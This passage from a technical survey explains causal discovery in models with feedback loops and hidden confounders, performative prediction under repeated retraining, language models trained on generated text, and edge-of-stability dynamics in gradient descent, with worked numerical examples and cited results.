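but not which combination belongs to which gene. X − 0.5Z = e could be the equation for X, or it could be the equation for Z, written Z = 2X − 2e. Each gene needs one equation, which leaves two possible models. One is the original. The other has a loop in the opposite direction, X → Z → Y → X, with all coefficients equal to 2. Reversing a loop turns its gain into one over the gain, here from 0.125 to 8, so at most one of the two is stable. (Normal disturbances would leave another possibility, since the opposite loop with coefficients of 0.5 gives exactly the same covariances as the original.)

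Jin, Lang and colleagues (2025) extend this to hidden confounders in *Bayesian Causal Discovery with Cycles and Latent Confounders* by assuming that the confounders are normally distributed and the disturbances are not. They prove that the data then determine a unique stable model, as long as no two loops share a variable. Under further assumptions, the data also determine the confounders' effects. The argument for normal confounders is that each one is the sum of many small unmeasured influences. This seems reasonable for a patient's general circumstances but not for a single hidden gene variant.

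Their method, BayCausal, estimates the graph and the number of confounders together. They tested it on a network of five variables without loops and on one of seven variables with two separate loops, each with two hidden confounders, and counted how often each method recovered all arrows exactly in 50 simulated data sets of 5,000 observations:

| Method | Allows loops | Allows hidden confounders | Exact recoveries, no loops | Exact recoveries, two loops |
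|---|---|---|---|---|
| BayCausal | yes | yes | 50 | 50 |
| BFCI | no | yes | 7 | 0 |
| RCD | no | yes | 6 | 0 |
| LiNG-D | yes | no | 0 | 0 |

With 1,000 observations, BayCausal still recovered the network with loops 43 times. The other methods never did, but that comparison is not very informative because none of them can represent a network with both loops and confounders. LiNG-D found all the true arrows in that network, but about 45% of the arrows it reported were false, because it has to explain confounding with extra arrows. In a more informative test, Jin and colleagues made the confounders non-normal, which violated their own assumption. BayCausal's score, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing, fell only to 0.92 without loops and 0.99 with them.

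The researchers also applied BayCausal to 6,777 observations of women with HIV. They found that a higher viral load lowers the count of CD4 immune cells, which doctors already knew, and that physical symptoms of depression and negative mood reinforce each other. This loop is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the sample size suggests because the data include repeated visits by the same women, which the model treats as independent. The theorem also requires every disturbance to be non-normal. To check this, the researchers showed that the measured variables aren't normal, but a variable can be non-normal because of any one of its causes.

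### Models that passive data can't separate

What remains if the hidden variables aren't normal either? Imagine an unmeasured protein L that acts on genes X and Y, while X acts on Y and back on L:

```
L = 0.4X + e_L
X = 0.5L + e_X
Y = 0.5L + 0.3X + e_Y
```

Solving the equations shows that e_L moves Y by 1.3 times as much as X, and e_X moves Y by half as much as X. A model without the loop has the same ratios:

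```
L = e_L
X = 0.5L + e_X
Y = 0.4L + 0.5X + e_Y
```

If e_L and e_X are 1.25 times as large in the second model, X and Y have the same joint distribution in both, so we can't tell from any amount of data on unperturbed cells whether X acts back on L. For some purposes that doesn't matter, since both models predict that randomising X changes Y by 0.5 per unit of X.

A worse problem is that the data don't show which disturbance is X's own. They show two independent influences that reach both genes, with ratios of 0.5 and 1.3, and either could be X's disturbance. If it is the one with the ratio of 1.3, randomising X changes Y by 1.3 per unit. One experiment on X would settle this. So would knowing that L's disturbance is normal and X's isn't, which is how the assumption of Jin and colleagues helps.

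In *Distributional Equivalence in Linear Non-Gaussian Latent-Variable Cyclic Causal Models*, Dai, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) describe exactly which graphs passive data can't distinguish in linear models with independent non-normal disturbances. They allow any arrangement of loops and hidden variables, after removing hidden variables that have no distinguishable effect of their own on the data. Two graphs are equivalent if and only if two kinds of change can turn one into the other, ignoring the names of the hidden variables.

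One change is to reverse loops that share no variables, as in the three-gene example. An arrow that enters a reversed loop from outside then points to the variable one step earlier in the original loop. If W acts on X in the original loop, it acts on Z in the reversed one.

The other change is to add or remove an arrow that makes no difference. To test an arrow from i to j, we match as many hidden variables other than i as possible, each with itself or with one of its direct effects. No variable can serve as a match more than once, and i and the variables it already acts on can't serve as matches at all. The arrow is undetectable if excluding j as well reduces the largest possible number of matches. In the loop-free model above, L acts on X and Y, and X acts on Y. To test an arrow from X to L, we exclude X and Y, so L can only be matched with itself. Excluding L as well reduces the number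 of matches from one to zero, so the arrow would be undetectable.

The classes of equivalent graphs can be large. With three observed and two hidden variables, Dai and colleagues count 480,640 graphs in 783 classes, an average of more than 600 per class. Identifying the class is still informative, because it rules out all the other classes, and some arrows may appear in every graph of the class.

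The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers the class, mainly as a proof of concept. It depends on a form of independent component analysis that works poorly in practice when there are more disturbances than measured variables. In simulations with limited data, the algorithm did better than earlier methods on dense graphs and worse on sparse ones.

### Shifts of unknown size

Another source of information is a change in conditions, such as a different nutrient or temperature, that pushes many genes at once without changing how they affect each other. The backShift method, mentioned earlier for its use of unknown shifts, requires them to vary from cell to cell and to be independent across genes and of the usual disturbances. In setting k, with Σₖ for the covariance matrix of the genes, Σₑ for that of the usual disturbances, and Dₖ for a diagonal matrix with the variances of the shifts,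 the model gives

(I − B)Σₖ(I − B)ᵀ = Σₑ + Dₖ.

Subtracting this equation for one setting from that for another removes Σₑ and with it all hidden confounding:

(I − B)(Σ₁ − Σ₀)(I − B)ᵀ = D₁ − D₀.

The right-hand side is diagonal, so each pair of genes gives one equation whose right-hand side is zero. Three genes have three pairs and six possible arrows, so one comparison between settings gives three equations for six unknowns. A second comparison gives three more equations, which is why the method needs at least three settings. As with non-normal disturbances, a condition on the loop gains must then rule out reversed loops.

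The method fails if two genes' shift variances always change in the same proportion, because we can then mix their equations without changing anything we observe. It also fails if a treatment shifts two genes in a correlated way, since the differences are then no longer diagonal. Disabling a gene completely doesn't fit the model either, because it replaces the gene's equation instead of adding a shift to it.

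### Using independences alone

All these methods assume linear equations. Without this assumption, researchers can look for independences in the data and keep only the graphs that imply them through σ-separation. This requires faithfulness and gives a set of possible graphs without coefficients.

The data can show which groups of genes may form loops and how the groups are connected, but not the order of the genes within a loop. This is because any two variables on the same loop are connected by a path that stays within it, and σ-separation never counts such a path as blocked, whichever other variables we condition on.

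Hyttinen, Hoyer and colleagues (2013), in *Discovering Cyclic Causal Models with Latent Variables*, use d-separation instead, and combine observational and experimental data sets that may cover different variables. In a linear loop of four genes, d-separation implies that opposite genes are independent given the other two, so the procedure can rule out arrows between opposite genes. In a nonlinear network this independence may fail, and the procedure might then reject the true graph.

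If the graph is known, the do-calculus, a set of rules for removing the do-operator from a formula, can sometimes express the effect of an intervention in terms of passive data. According to Dadgostari and Nazemi, Forré and Mooij extended it in 2019 to models with loops and hidden variables. If W acts on the three-gene loop and shares no hidden cause with it, the rules imply that the loop's variables have the same distribution whether we set W to a value or observe it at that value. The rules don't allow this exchange for the effect of X on Y, because knowing X would have to block every influence that reaches Y through X, and inside a loop it doesn't. We did find this effect from passive data by using W as an instrument, but only because we assumed linear equations.

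### Nonlinear networks and perturbed cancer cells

*Differentiable Cyclic Causal Discovery Under Unmeasured Confounders* (Sethuraman and Fekri, 2025) presents DCCD-CONF, a method that handles nonlinear equations, loops and hidden confounders together. It represents the equations with neural networks and the confounders with correlations between normally distributed disturbances. The algorithm maximizes the likelihood of the data from all experiments by alternating between updating the equations and graph and updating the correlations.

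The method requires knowing which gene each experiment targets, and its equations must form a contraction, which rules out a genetic switch with two stable states. Under faithfulness and some further conditions, the best-scoring graph implies the same σ-separations as the true graph in every experiment, but it may not be the true graph. It is still an open problem which experiments would guarantee full recovery of the graph in the nonlinear case.

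In simulations with ten variables and one experiment on each, LLC did slightly better when the equations were close to linear, and DCCD-CONF did better when they were clearly nonlinear. With fewer than three experiments, all the methods performed about the same, so DCCD-CONF's more flexible model did not make up for the lack of experiments.

Sethuraman and Fekri also used data from 218,331 melanoma cells in which biologists had disabled individual genes. The cells came from three conditions: untreated, grown with immune cells, and treated with interferon-γ, an immune signal. The researchers selected 61 genes and set aside a tenth of the data for testing. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on the test data, where lower is better, with standard deviations over several runs in parentheses. NODAGS allows nonlinear loops but no confounders, and DCDI allows neither loops nor confounders.

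| Method | Untreated | With immune cells | Interferon-γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCCD-CONF | 1.375 (0.103) | 1.245 (0.039) | 1.235 (0.338) |
| LLC | 1.385 (0.039) | 1.325 (0.029) | 1.430 (0.048) |
| NODAGS | 1.465 (0.015) | 1.406 (0.012) | 1.504 (0.009) |
| DCDI | 1.523 (0.036) | 1.367 (0.018) | 1.517 (0.041) |

DCCD-CONF has the best average in every condition, but its lead over LLC is smaller than its own standard deviation for untreated cells (0.010) and for cells treated with interferon-γ (0.195). The lead is clearly larger than the spread only for cells grown with immune cells (0.080).

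LLC, a linear method then 13 years old, beat the nonlinear NODAGS in all three conditions, perhaps because LLC allows for confounders. Sethuraman and Fekri likewise take their results as a sign that confounders are common in real systems. They may be right, but correlated disturbances can also compensate for errors in the model's equations. Nobody knows the true network of these 61 genes, so the scores measure only how well a model predicts, and a model can predict well even if some of its arrows are wrong.

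### Variables seen only through unknown sensors

So far each measurement has been of one known variable, but a fluorescence reading may mix the signals of several proteins in unknown proportions. Suppose two proteins affect each other with the roommates' coefficients, V₁ = 0.5V₂ + e₁ and V₂ = 0.4V₁ + e₂, and each sensor measures one protein. One unit of e₁ then raises the first reading by 1.25 and the second by 0.5, and one unit of e₂ raises them by 0.625 and 1.25. Two proteins that don't interact would give the same readings if the first sensor measured 1.25V₁ + 0.625V₂ and the second measured 0.5V₁ + 1.25V₂.

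In general, if H is the matrix that turns the variables into readings, the readings are H(I − B)⁻¹e. Passive data can at best reveal the product H(I − B)⁻¹, and for any other matrix of coefficients B′ with I − B′ invertible, the sensor matrix

H′ = H(I − B)⁻¹(I − B′)

gives the same product. Dadgostari and Nazemi conclude that with unknown wiring and unknown sensors, passive data from a stable linear system with two or more variables say nothing about B. Non-normal disturbances don't help, because they only identify the product. Shifts don't help either, since they reach the readings through the same product.

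An intervention that changes an equation does help. When researchers hold V₁ fixed, the first sensor stays constant if it reads only V₁ but still varies with V₂ if it reads a mixture. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove that intervening on each variable, one at a time, identifies the coefficients and the sensors up to the order and scale of the hidden variables. The result requires non-normal disturbances, sensors that stay the same throughout, and responses that researchers can match across experiments. Researchers can skip the intervention on one variable only if that variable acts directly on all the others. One intervention is therefore enough for the two proteins, but the three-gene loop needs all three because each gene acts directly on only one other. Researchers may need fewer interventions if they calibrate the sensors beforehand or already know which arrows can exist.

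## A predictor retrained on outcomes it influences

When a bank's model predicts that an applicant will default, the bank charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank retrains the model on those loans, the data partly reflect the old model's predictions. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions that influence their own target "performative" and studies what happens when a developer keeps retraining on the resulting data.

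A prediction can prevent the outcome it predicts or help bring it about. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two kinds of hospital model. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents it. If a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors may stop life-saving treatment, and the patient dies. Economists worried about such effects long before machine learning. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023), Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that these effects make economic forecasting impossible. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome lies within fixed limits and responds continuously to the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

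### Stable and optimal models

Perdomo and colleagues give an example about a biased coin, which we can read as a lender with two groups of applicants. Those with x = 1 have missed payments before, and those with x = −1 haven't. The model predicts that an applicant will default with probability ½ + θx. The actual probability is ½ + μx + εθx, where μ sets the difference between the groups that would exist without feedback, and ε is the strength of the feedback. For illustration, let μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25.

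If the model predicts 50% for everyone (θ = 0), the default rates are 70% and 30%. Retraining with squared loss sets each group's prediction to its default rate, so the next model has θ = 0.2. The lender now charges the first group more and the second less, which moves the default rates to 75% and 25%. The model after that has θ = 0.25, and the next one 0.2625. Each round closes three quarters of the remaining distance to the point where retraining returns the same model:

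θ = μ + εθ, so θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.2/0.75 = 0.267.

Such a model is performatively stable, meaning that no other model has a lower loss on the data that this one produces. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when we judge every model on the data that it causes itself. In the example this loss is

¼ − 2μθ + (1 − 2ε)θ²,

which is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

The optimal model predicts a default rate of 90% in the first group, but the actual rate is 80%. This exaggeration lowers the average loss to 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because it pushes the two groups' default rates further apart and so makes defaults easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning from the data as they are. On the stable model's data, the optimal model would have a loss of 0.197, so it looks worse until the lender deploys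 it. "Optimal" refers only to prediction error and doesn't account for the harm to borrowers whom higher interest rates push into default.

A stable model can also cause harm. At the stable point, the lender predicts a default rate of 76.7% for the first group and observes exactly that, although the rate would be 70% if everyone paid the same interest. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data never contradict them.

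### The loop drawn in two ways

*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2024) describes each round with an acyclic SCM. The predictive model's parameters are an external input. They and the person's features determine the prediction, which affects the outcome. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) likewise treats deploying a model as an intervention on a causal diagram. The loop appears only with retraining, which makes the next model depend on the last round's outcomes.

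Let b be the distance of the groups' actual default rates from 50%. The cyclic SCM is

```
θ = b            retraining
b = μ + εθ       borrowers' response
```

with a loop gain of ε. In the unrolled graph, each round t has its own copy of both variables:

```
b(t)   = μ + εθ(t)
θ(t+1) = b(t)
```

The arrows run θ(0) → b(0) → θ(1) → b(1) and so on, and μ has an arrow to every b. The table compares the two graphs on three questions.

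| Question | Cyclic graph | Unrolled graph | Fewer assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is b if the lender freezes the model at θ = 0.25? | 0.2625 | 0.2625 in every round | cyclic |
| What happens to a stable model if μ rises to 0.23 for good? | θ rises from 0.267 to 0.307 | θ is 0.297, then 0.304, then 0.306, … | cyclic, for the end point |
| What is θ after two rounds, starting from 0? | no answer | 0.25 | unrolled |

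Freezing the model is the perfect intervention do(θ = 0.25), which breaks the loop by removing the retraining equation, so the answer doesn't depend on whether retraining would have converged. If borrowers take several rounds to respond, the cyclic graph requires only their final default rates, while the unrolled graph also requires how quickly they reach those rates. Using either graph requires assuming that borrowers respond to a frozen model as they would to the same model in a series of retrained ones. Only the unrolled graph can represent a lender who skips one update and then resumes retraining.

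The rise in μ is a shift intervention, so the loop amplifies it from 0.03 to 0.04. To use the cyclic graph here, we must assume that retraining converges and that μ stays at its new value long enough for it to do so. The answer is then the same whether the lender retrains monthly or yearly, and on the latest loans or on all loans so far. The unrolled graph lets us check convergence, but only after we specify the retraining schedule and data. With ε = 0.25, three rounds of retraining cover 98% of the change. With ε = 0.9, it would take 22 rounds to cover 90%, so the equilibrium would be of little use to a lender who retrains once a year.

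The state after two rounds depends on the starting value, the timing and the choice of training data. For example, if the lender trains on all past loans with equal weight for each round, the second model has θ = 0.225, the average of 0.2 and 0.25, although the stable point is still 0.267. The unrolled graph must specify all three, but the cyclic graph cannot represent any of them.

Sampling error is another reason to keep track of rounds. With 1,000 loans per round, the estimate of b is typically off by about 0.013, and the error is new each round. The retrained models vary around 0.267 with a standard deviation of 0.014. The cyclic graph would give a standard deviation of 0.018, because it treats the error as fixed while the loop converges.

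The retraining rounds also help the lender identify μ and ε. At the stable point the lender sees only 0.267, which fits μ = 0.2 with ε = 0.25 as well as μ = 0.267 with no feedback. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that three successive models are enough to distinguish these cases. In the example, θ goes from 0 to 0.2 to 0.25, and the ratio of the second step to the first is 0.05/0.2 = 0.25, which is ε. The lender can then calculate μ and go straight to the stable model. This works only if nothing else changes between rounds. If μ rose to 0.21 between the two rounds, the ratio would be 0.3 instead of 0.25. Close to the stable point, the steps are also so small that sampling error would be much larger than them.

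### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a unique stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and

ε < γ/β.

In this general setting, the earth mover's distance between the data distributions of two models is at most ε times the distance between the models' parameters. The earth mover's distance is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The constant γ is the minimum curvature of the loss as the parameters change, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the data or the parameters change. The more strongly the loss is curved, the less a small change in the data can move its minimum. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so retraining is a contraction if εβ/γ is below one. In the loan example, β and γ are both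 2, so the factor is ε.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of these conditions is dropped. In one counterexample, the loss is linear, so γ is zero. The only stable model is 0, but retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever, however weakly the model influences the data. With a curved loss, retraining can also fail to converge whenever ε is at least γ/β.

Retraining can still converge in a system that violates the condition. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender using 18,357 records from a public Kaggle credit data set, 45% of them defaults. A logistic regression predicted default from ten features. To lower their predicted risk, applicants changed three of these features (use of credit lines, number of open credit lines and number of real estate loans) by amounts proportional to ε. Their actual defaults stayed the same. The condition required ε to be below about 0.02. Retraining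 converged within a few rounds when ε was small and diverged when it was large. A variant that takes only one gradient step per round also converged for small ε, although none of the tested values met its stricter condition.

### Stability without contraction

Sometimes changing the training data is enough to make retraining converge. Suppose predictions are strongly self-negating, with ε = −1.5 and μ = 0.2, so the stable point is 0.2/2.5 = 0.08. Retraining on the latest round gives 0.2, −0.1, 0.35 and −0.325, and the swings grow until the probabilities reach their bounds. Retraining on all rounds so far, with the same cyclic graph, gives 0.2, 0.05, 0.075 and 0.078.

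Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that a developer can obtain a stable mixture of models without assuming anything about how people respond. The developer picks one model from the mixture at random for each new case, and the mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces. The developer builds the mixture by running a no-regret algorithm and mixing all the models from the run. The average loss of such an algorithm approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, whatever data arrive. Retraining on all past data is a no-regret algorithm if the loss is strongly convex. The no-regret guarantee holds even against an opponent who chooses each round's data after seeing the model, so it also covers a population that reacts to the model.

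Earlier results excluded sudden jumps in people's response, but institutions often act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo mention schools that help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. In Wisconsin, the actual chance of graduating jumps at that cutoff. When the response jumps, a stable model may not exist. Even when the response is continuous but too strong for contraction, finding a single stable model is PPAD-hard, so no efficient general method is known.

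A stable mixture may be useless for the model's purpose. We can simplify an alarm example from Boeken and colleagues to one group of patients. Without follow-up care, 60% of them return to hospital, and with it none do. Staff provide the care if the predicted risk is at least 50%. The first model predicts 60%, so everyone gets care and nobody returns. The retrained model therefore predicts 0%, nobody gets care, and 60% return, so no prediction is stable.

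If the hospital instead retrains on all past rounds, the prediction hovers around 50%, and patients get care in only about one round in six. This mixture is stable in the sense of Farina and Perdomo, but half of all patients return, whereas none would if the alarm always sounded. Boeken and colleagues propose predicting the risk that patients would face if the hospital didn't use the model, which is 60% in every round. The hospital can't estimate this risk just from features and outcomes recorded while the alarm is in use. It needs an experiment, or further measurements that together account for how the alarm changes outcomes, such as the treatment each patient received.

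A self-fulfilling cutoff leads to the opposite problem. Suppose 30% of patients die with treatment and 95% die without it, and doctors stop treatment when the predicted risk is above 50%. Predictions of 30% and 95% are both stable because each produces data that confirm it. As with the moody roommates, the equations alone don't determine which one occurs. If the first model is too pessimistic, retraining never corrects it.

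### What retraining selects

Hardt asks what retraining converges to when a model's influence is large. In one example, a video site predicts how long visitors will watch each video and displays videos with higher predictions more prominently. Suppose the average watch time is 0.1q + 0.9 × prediction, where q is the video's quality. The stable prediction is 0.1q/(1 − 0.9) = q, so retraining converges to the video's quality even though the prediction has nine times as much weight as quality in the formula. Convergence is slow because each round removes only a tenth of the remaining error.

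If the weight on the prediction is 1.5, the only fixed point is 0.1q/(1 − 1.5) = −0.2q, which ranks the videos in reverse order, and retraining moves away from it. To fix this, Hardt adds a penalty δ on large predictions, which divides each retrained model by 1 + δ. With δ = 3, retraining converges to 0.04q. These predictions are far too small, but they rank the videos correctly, which is enough for a site that only needs a ranking. A lender who needs probabilities would have to correct the scale, which requires estimating the feedback.

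The order is right only if the feedback is equally strong for all videos. Suppose one video has a quality of 1 and a feedback of 0.5, and another has a quality of 0.8 but is on the front page, where the feedback is 0.9. Their stable predictions are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and 0.08/0.1 = 0.8, so the worse video ranks first. Hardt's equations allow for such differences, and the paper notes that the stable predictions may then no longer line up with the signal. Real sites give some items far more exposure than others, so the claim that retraining finds quality seems too optimistic for them.

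### Prediction intervals at equilibrium

A lender may want a range for each prediction as well as a single number. Conformal prediction constructs such ranges from the model's errors on held-out cases. For example, if 90% of the errors are below 5 points, the range is the prediction plus or minus 5 points. These ranges will contain at least 90% of new outcomes on average if new cases come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Deploying or retraining the model can break this condition.

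Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study prediction ranges that are valid for the data at the stable point. Their sensitivity L limits how much the probability of any event can change relative to the change in the model. If L is below one, the number of cases needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as many as without feedback for L = 0.5 and 100 times as many for L = 0.9. It grows because a small error about people's response becomes 1/(1 − L) times as large at equilibrium, which is the same amplification we saw with μ. In their simulations, bringing coverage to within 2 percentage points of the target took about 107/(1 − L)² + 97 cases, or about 200 without feedback and 1,290 for L = 0.7.

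If L is one or more, no method can guarantee both 90% coverage and ranges that exclude any values. For example, the probability of the outcome could always be the prediction plus 0.001 in one population and the prediction minus 0.001 in another, within limits of 0.001 and 0.999. The two populations produce almost the same data under any one model, but repeated retraining moves the prediction to 0.999 in the first and to 0.001 in the second. For any sample size, there is a shift too small to detect that would have the same effect. This is a worst-case result, and a particular system with L above one may be easier.

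Mahrous and Di Pietro also ran an experiment with the Kaggle credit data, in which simulated applicants manipulated their features. One method calibrated its ranges on the original data. The other retrained the model repeatedly, averaged the later versions and calibrated on fresh data from the averaged model. The target coverage was 90% for both. As manipulation became stronger, the first method's coverage fell well below 90% while its ranges kept nearly the same width. The second method stayed close to 90% by giving much wider ranges.

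The two methods differ in both retraining and calibration, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Fresh calibration may account for much of the difference. The first step of the paper's proof implies that a lender who deploys any model, freezes it and then calibrates on new cases gets 90% coverage for that model's data, whatever L is, so the lender needs an equilibrium only if retraining will continue.

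### Training on model-generated data

When the loop gain is exactly one, the loan example has no stable model if μ is nonzero, and every model is stable if μ is zero. The second case occurs when a language model trains only on text generated by its predecessor.

Hardt describes the general situation with the probabilities P that a model assigns to the next word in each context. If a share λ of the training text comes from the current model and the rest from a fixed source of real text with probabilities P*, an ideally trained successor has

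P(t+1) = (1 − λ)P* + λP(t).

If λ is 0.9, the distance to P* shrinks by 10% per round, so even a small share of real text is enough for the model to converge to P*. The share may decline over time, as long as the shares of all rounds add up to infinity. If the developer keeps all old text and adds one part real to nine parts generated text each round, the model still converges to P*, but very slowly. After t rounds the distance is roughly proportional to t^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

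With λ = 1 the equation becomes P(t+1) = P(t), so every language model is a fixed point. The cyclic equation P = P doesn't determine which one we will see, because that depends entirely on the first model, which only the unrolled graph includes.

In practice the model wouldn't even stay where it started, because each round uses a finite sample. Suppose a rare word makes up 0.1% of the text and each successor trains on 1,000 generated words. The chance that the sample omits the rare word is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, a successor that copies the sample's frequencies never produces the word again. Hardt cites several studies in which models repeatedly trained on generated text lose parts of the original distribution in this way or degrade in other ways. Including real text in every round prevents permanent loss, because the word can reappear in the real text.

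However, real text doesn't guarantee that the model converges to P* if people select which outputs to publish. Suppose half of the answers in real text are flattering, and people are twice as likely to post a model's answer if it flatters them. Without real text in the training data, the share of flattering answers rises from 50% to 67%, 80% and 89% in successive rounds, and approaches 100%. With 10% real text in each round, it settles at about 91%. A cyclic model would correctly predict this loop's single stable fixed point, but only if the modeler includes the selection in the equation.

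## Gradient descent with large steps: feedback inside a training run

Retraining closes a loop through the outside world, but each training run also contains a loop. Gradient descent computes the gradient, which is how the loss would change if each weight of a neural network increased slightly, then moves all the weights a step in the direction that lowers the loss. This forms a loop because the new weights determine the next gradient. Whether the weights settle depends on the size of the steps.

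### Noise around a minimum

Take a single weight w near a minimum at w = 0, where the loss is ½λw². The constant λ is the curvature, and the gradient is λw. Developers usually estimate the gradient from a small batch of examples, which adds a fresh error at each step. If the error has variance s² and the step size is η, then

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(λw(t) + error) = (1 − ηλ)w(t) − η·error.

The weight therefore behaves like the digital controller, with a multiplier of 1 − ηλ and noise of variance η²s², and the Stein equation gives its long-run variance V:

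V = (1 − ηλ)²V + η²s², so V = ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)).

Let λ = 10. Raising the step size from 0.1 to 0.19 increases the variance from 0.01s² to 0.19s², while the equilibrium stays at zero. At a step size of 0.2, which is 2/λ, the variance grows without bound, and with larger steps the weight moves away from the minimum even without noise.

A cyclic model that kept the error fixed while the loop settled would give w = −error/λ, with a variance of s²/λ² = 0.01s² for every step size. This variance is correct at η = 0.1 only because ηλ is then 1 and each step lands on the minimum for its own batch.

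Liu, Ziyin and Ueda (2020) derived the long-run distribution for this kind of loss, with and without momentum, in *Noise and Fluctuation of Finite Learning Rate Stochastic Gradient Descent*. They found that the fluctuations are much larger than a continuous-time theory predicts and have a different shape. Our example shows both effects. In continuous time, the Lyapunov equation gives V = ηs²/(2λ), which at η = 0.19 is 0.0095s², a twentieth of the correct value. For a second weight with curvature 1 and the same noise, it gives 0.095s², close to the correct 0.105s². The continuous-time theory therefore predicts that the second weight has ten times the variance of the first, but the correct variance is only a little more than half that of the first.

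A linear equilibrium model suits this case well. Adding a constant c to the gradient moves the average weight by −c/λ at any step size below 0.2.

### Sharpness that rises to the limit

The curvature of a neural network's loss differs between directions and changes during training. The sharpness is the largest curvature at the current weights, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. By the calculation above, gradient descent becomes unstable when the sharpness exceeds 2/η, so we might expect the sharpness to stay below that limit in every successful run.

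*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that the sharpness rises until it reaches 2/η, where η is the step size, and then hovers there, while the loss sometimes goes up but falls in the long run. When the researchers lowered the step size, the sharpness immediately started to rise again and stopped at the new, higher limit. The step size therefore changes the equilibrium here, unlike in the case of a single weight.

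In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) follow one such run in detail. They trained a vision transformer on part of CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photos, using all the examples at every step, so there was no sampling noise. With a step size of 0.01, the sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then jumped back and forth along the sharpest direction by growing amounts, and the loss rose. But the run didn't diverge. The sharpness suddenly dropped below 200, the jumps shrank, and the cycle began again.

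Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain the drop. We can see how it works in a valley that slopes gently downhill and gets narrower on the way. A loss with this shape, which Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, discusses as the simplest candidate, is

L = ½vx² − αv.

Here x is the position across the valley, and v is both the position along it and the curvature across it. Gradient descent gives

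```
x(t+1) = (1 − ηv)·x(t)
v(t+1) = v(t) + η(α − x(t)²/2)
```

On the valley floor, where x = 0, v rises steadily because the loss falls as v increases. Once v exceeds 2/η, any small x changes sign at each step and grows. But when x is large, the loss is higher where v is larger and the valley narrower, so gradient descent pushes v back down.

Damian and colleagues derive the same pattern for general losses from a third-order Taylor expansion. With x for the size of the oscillation and y for the sharpness minus 2/η, their simplified model is

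```
x′ = xy
y′ = α − βx²/2
```

where one step of gradient descent takes η units of time. The constant α is the rate at which reducing the loss raises the sharpness, and β measures how strongly the oscillation lowers it. (In the valley, β = 1.) The model takes a positive α for granted. Sharpness does tend to rise when neural networks train, but Cohen and colleagues note that theory doesn't yet explain why.

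### The loop as a causal system

Damian and colleagues treat these equations as a dynamical system. The causal analysis that follows isn't theirs, and its numbers are invented for illustration. Setting both rates to zero gives

```
0 = xy             from the rate of x
0 = α − βx²/2      from the rate of y
```

At an equilibrium with some oscillation, the equation for x determines the excess sharpness, y = 0, and the equation for y determines the size of the oscillation, x = √(2α/β). Each equation thus determines the other's variable, much as the rate equation for the depth determines the outflow in the bathtub. Like the heater with integral action, the oscillation keeps growing until the excess sharpness is gone.

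If something doubles α, the sharpness therefore returns to the same value and the oscillation gets larger, though we might expect the network to end up sharper. The table shows this and some other interventions for α = 0.02, β = 1 and η = 0.1.

| What someone does | Sharpness | Oscillation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 0.2 |
| Doubles α to 0.04 | 20 | 0.28 |
| Halves the step size to 0.05 | 40 | 0.2 |
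| Holds the oscillation at 0 | keeps rising | 0 |
| Holds the oscillation at 0.3 | keeps falling | 0.3 |
| Holds the sharpness at 20 | 20 | stays at its current size |

Holding the oscillation at zero removes the equilibrium, because this intervention replaces the equation for x and leaves 0 = α, which is false. In a real network, α changes during training, so the sharpness rises only while α stays positive. The theorem of Mooij and colleagues about deriving an SCM from rates of change doesn't apply here, since neither variable settles when we hold the other fixed.

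Berthier simulated something close to this intervention. In the simple valley nothing pushes x away from zero, so x becomes extremely small while the sharpness is still below the limit of 2/η. The sharpness then passes that limit and keeps rising for a long time. By the time the oscillation is large enough to matter, it is so strong that the run diverges. A slight slope across the valley prevents the divergence. Berthier conjectures that some disturbance of this kind is always necessary, though noise or rounding errors may be enough.

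Without any intervention, the equilibrium exists but the model doesn't settle there. Write p and q for small deviations of x and y from their equilibrium values. Then

```
p′ =  √(2α/β)·q
q′ = −√(2αβ)·p
```

and the eigenvalues are ±i√(2α). Their real part is exactly zero, as at a Hopf point, so the deviations persist. With α = 0.02 they repeat about every 31 units of time, or 314 steps. Damian and colleagues show that a change of variables turns the model into the earlier one of rabbits and wolves.

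They also find a quantity that stays constant throughout a cycle,

z − ln z − 1 + y²/α, where z = βx²/(2α),

so we can calculate how large the swings are. If the oscillation has a size of 0.02 when the sharpness first passes 20, the sharpness peaks at 20.27 and the oscillation at 0.51. If the oscillation starts at 0.002, the peaks are 20.41 and 0.68. The smaller oscillation takes longer to become strong enough to lower the sharpness, so the sharpness overshoots by more.

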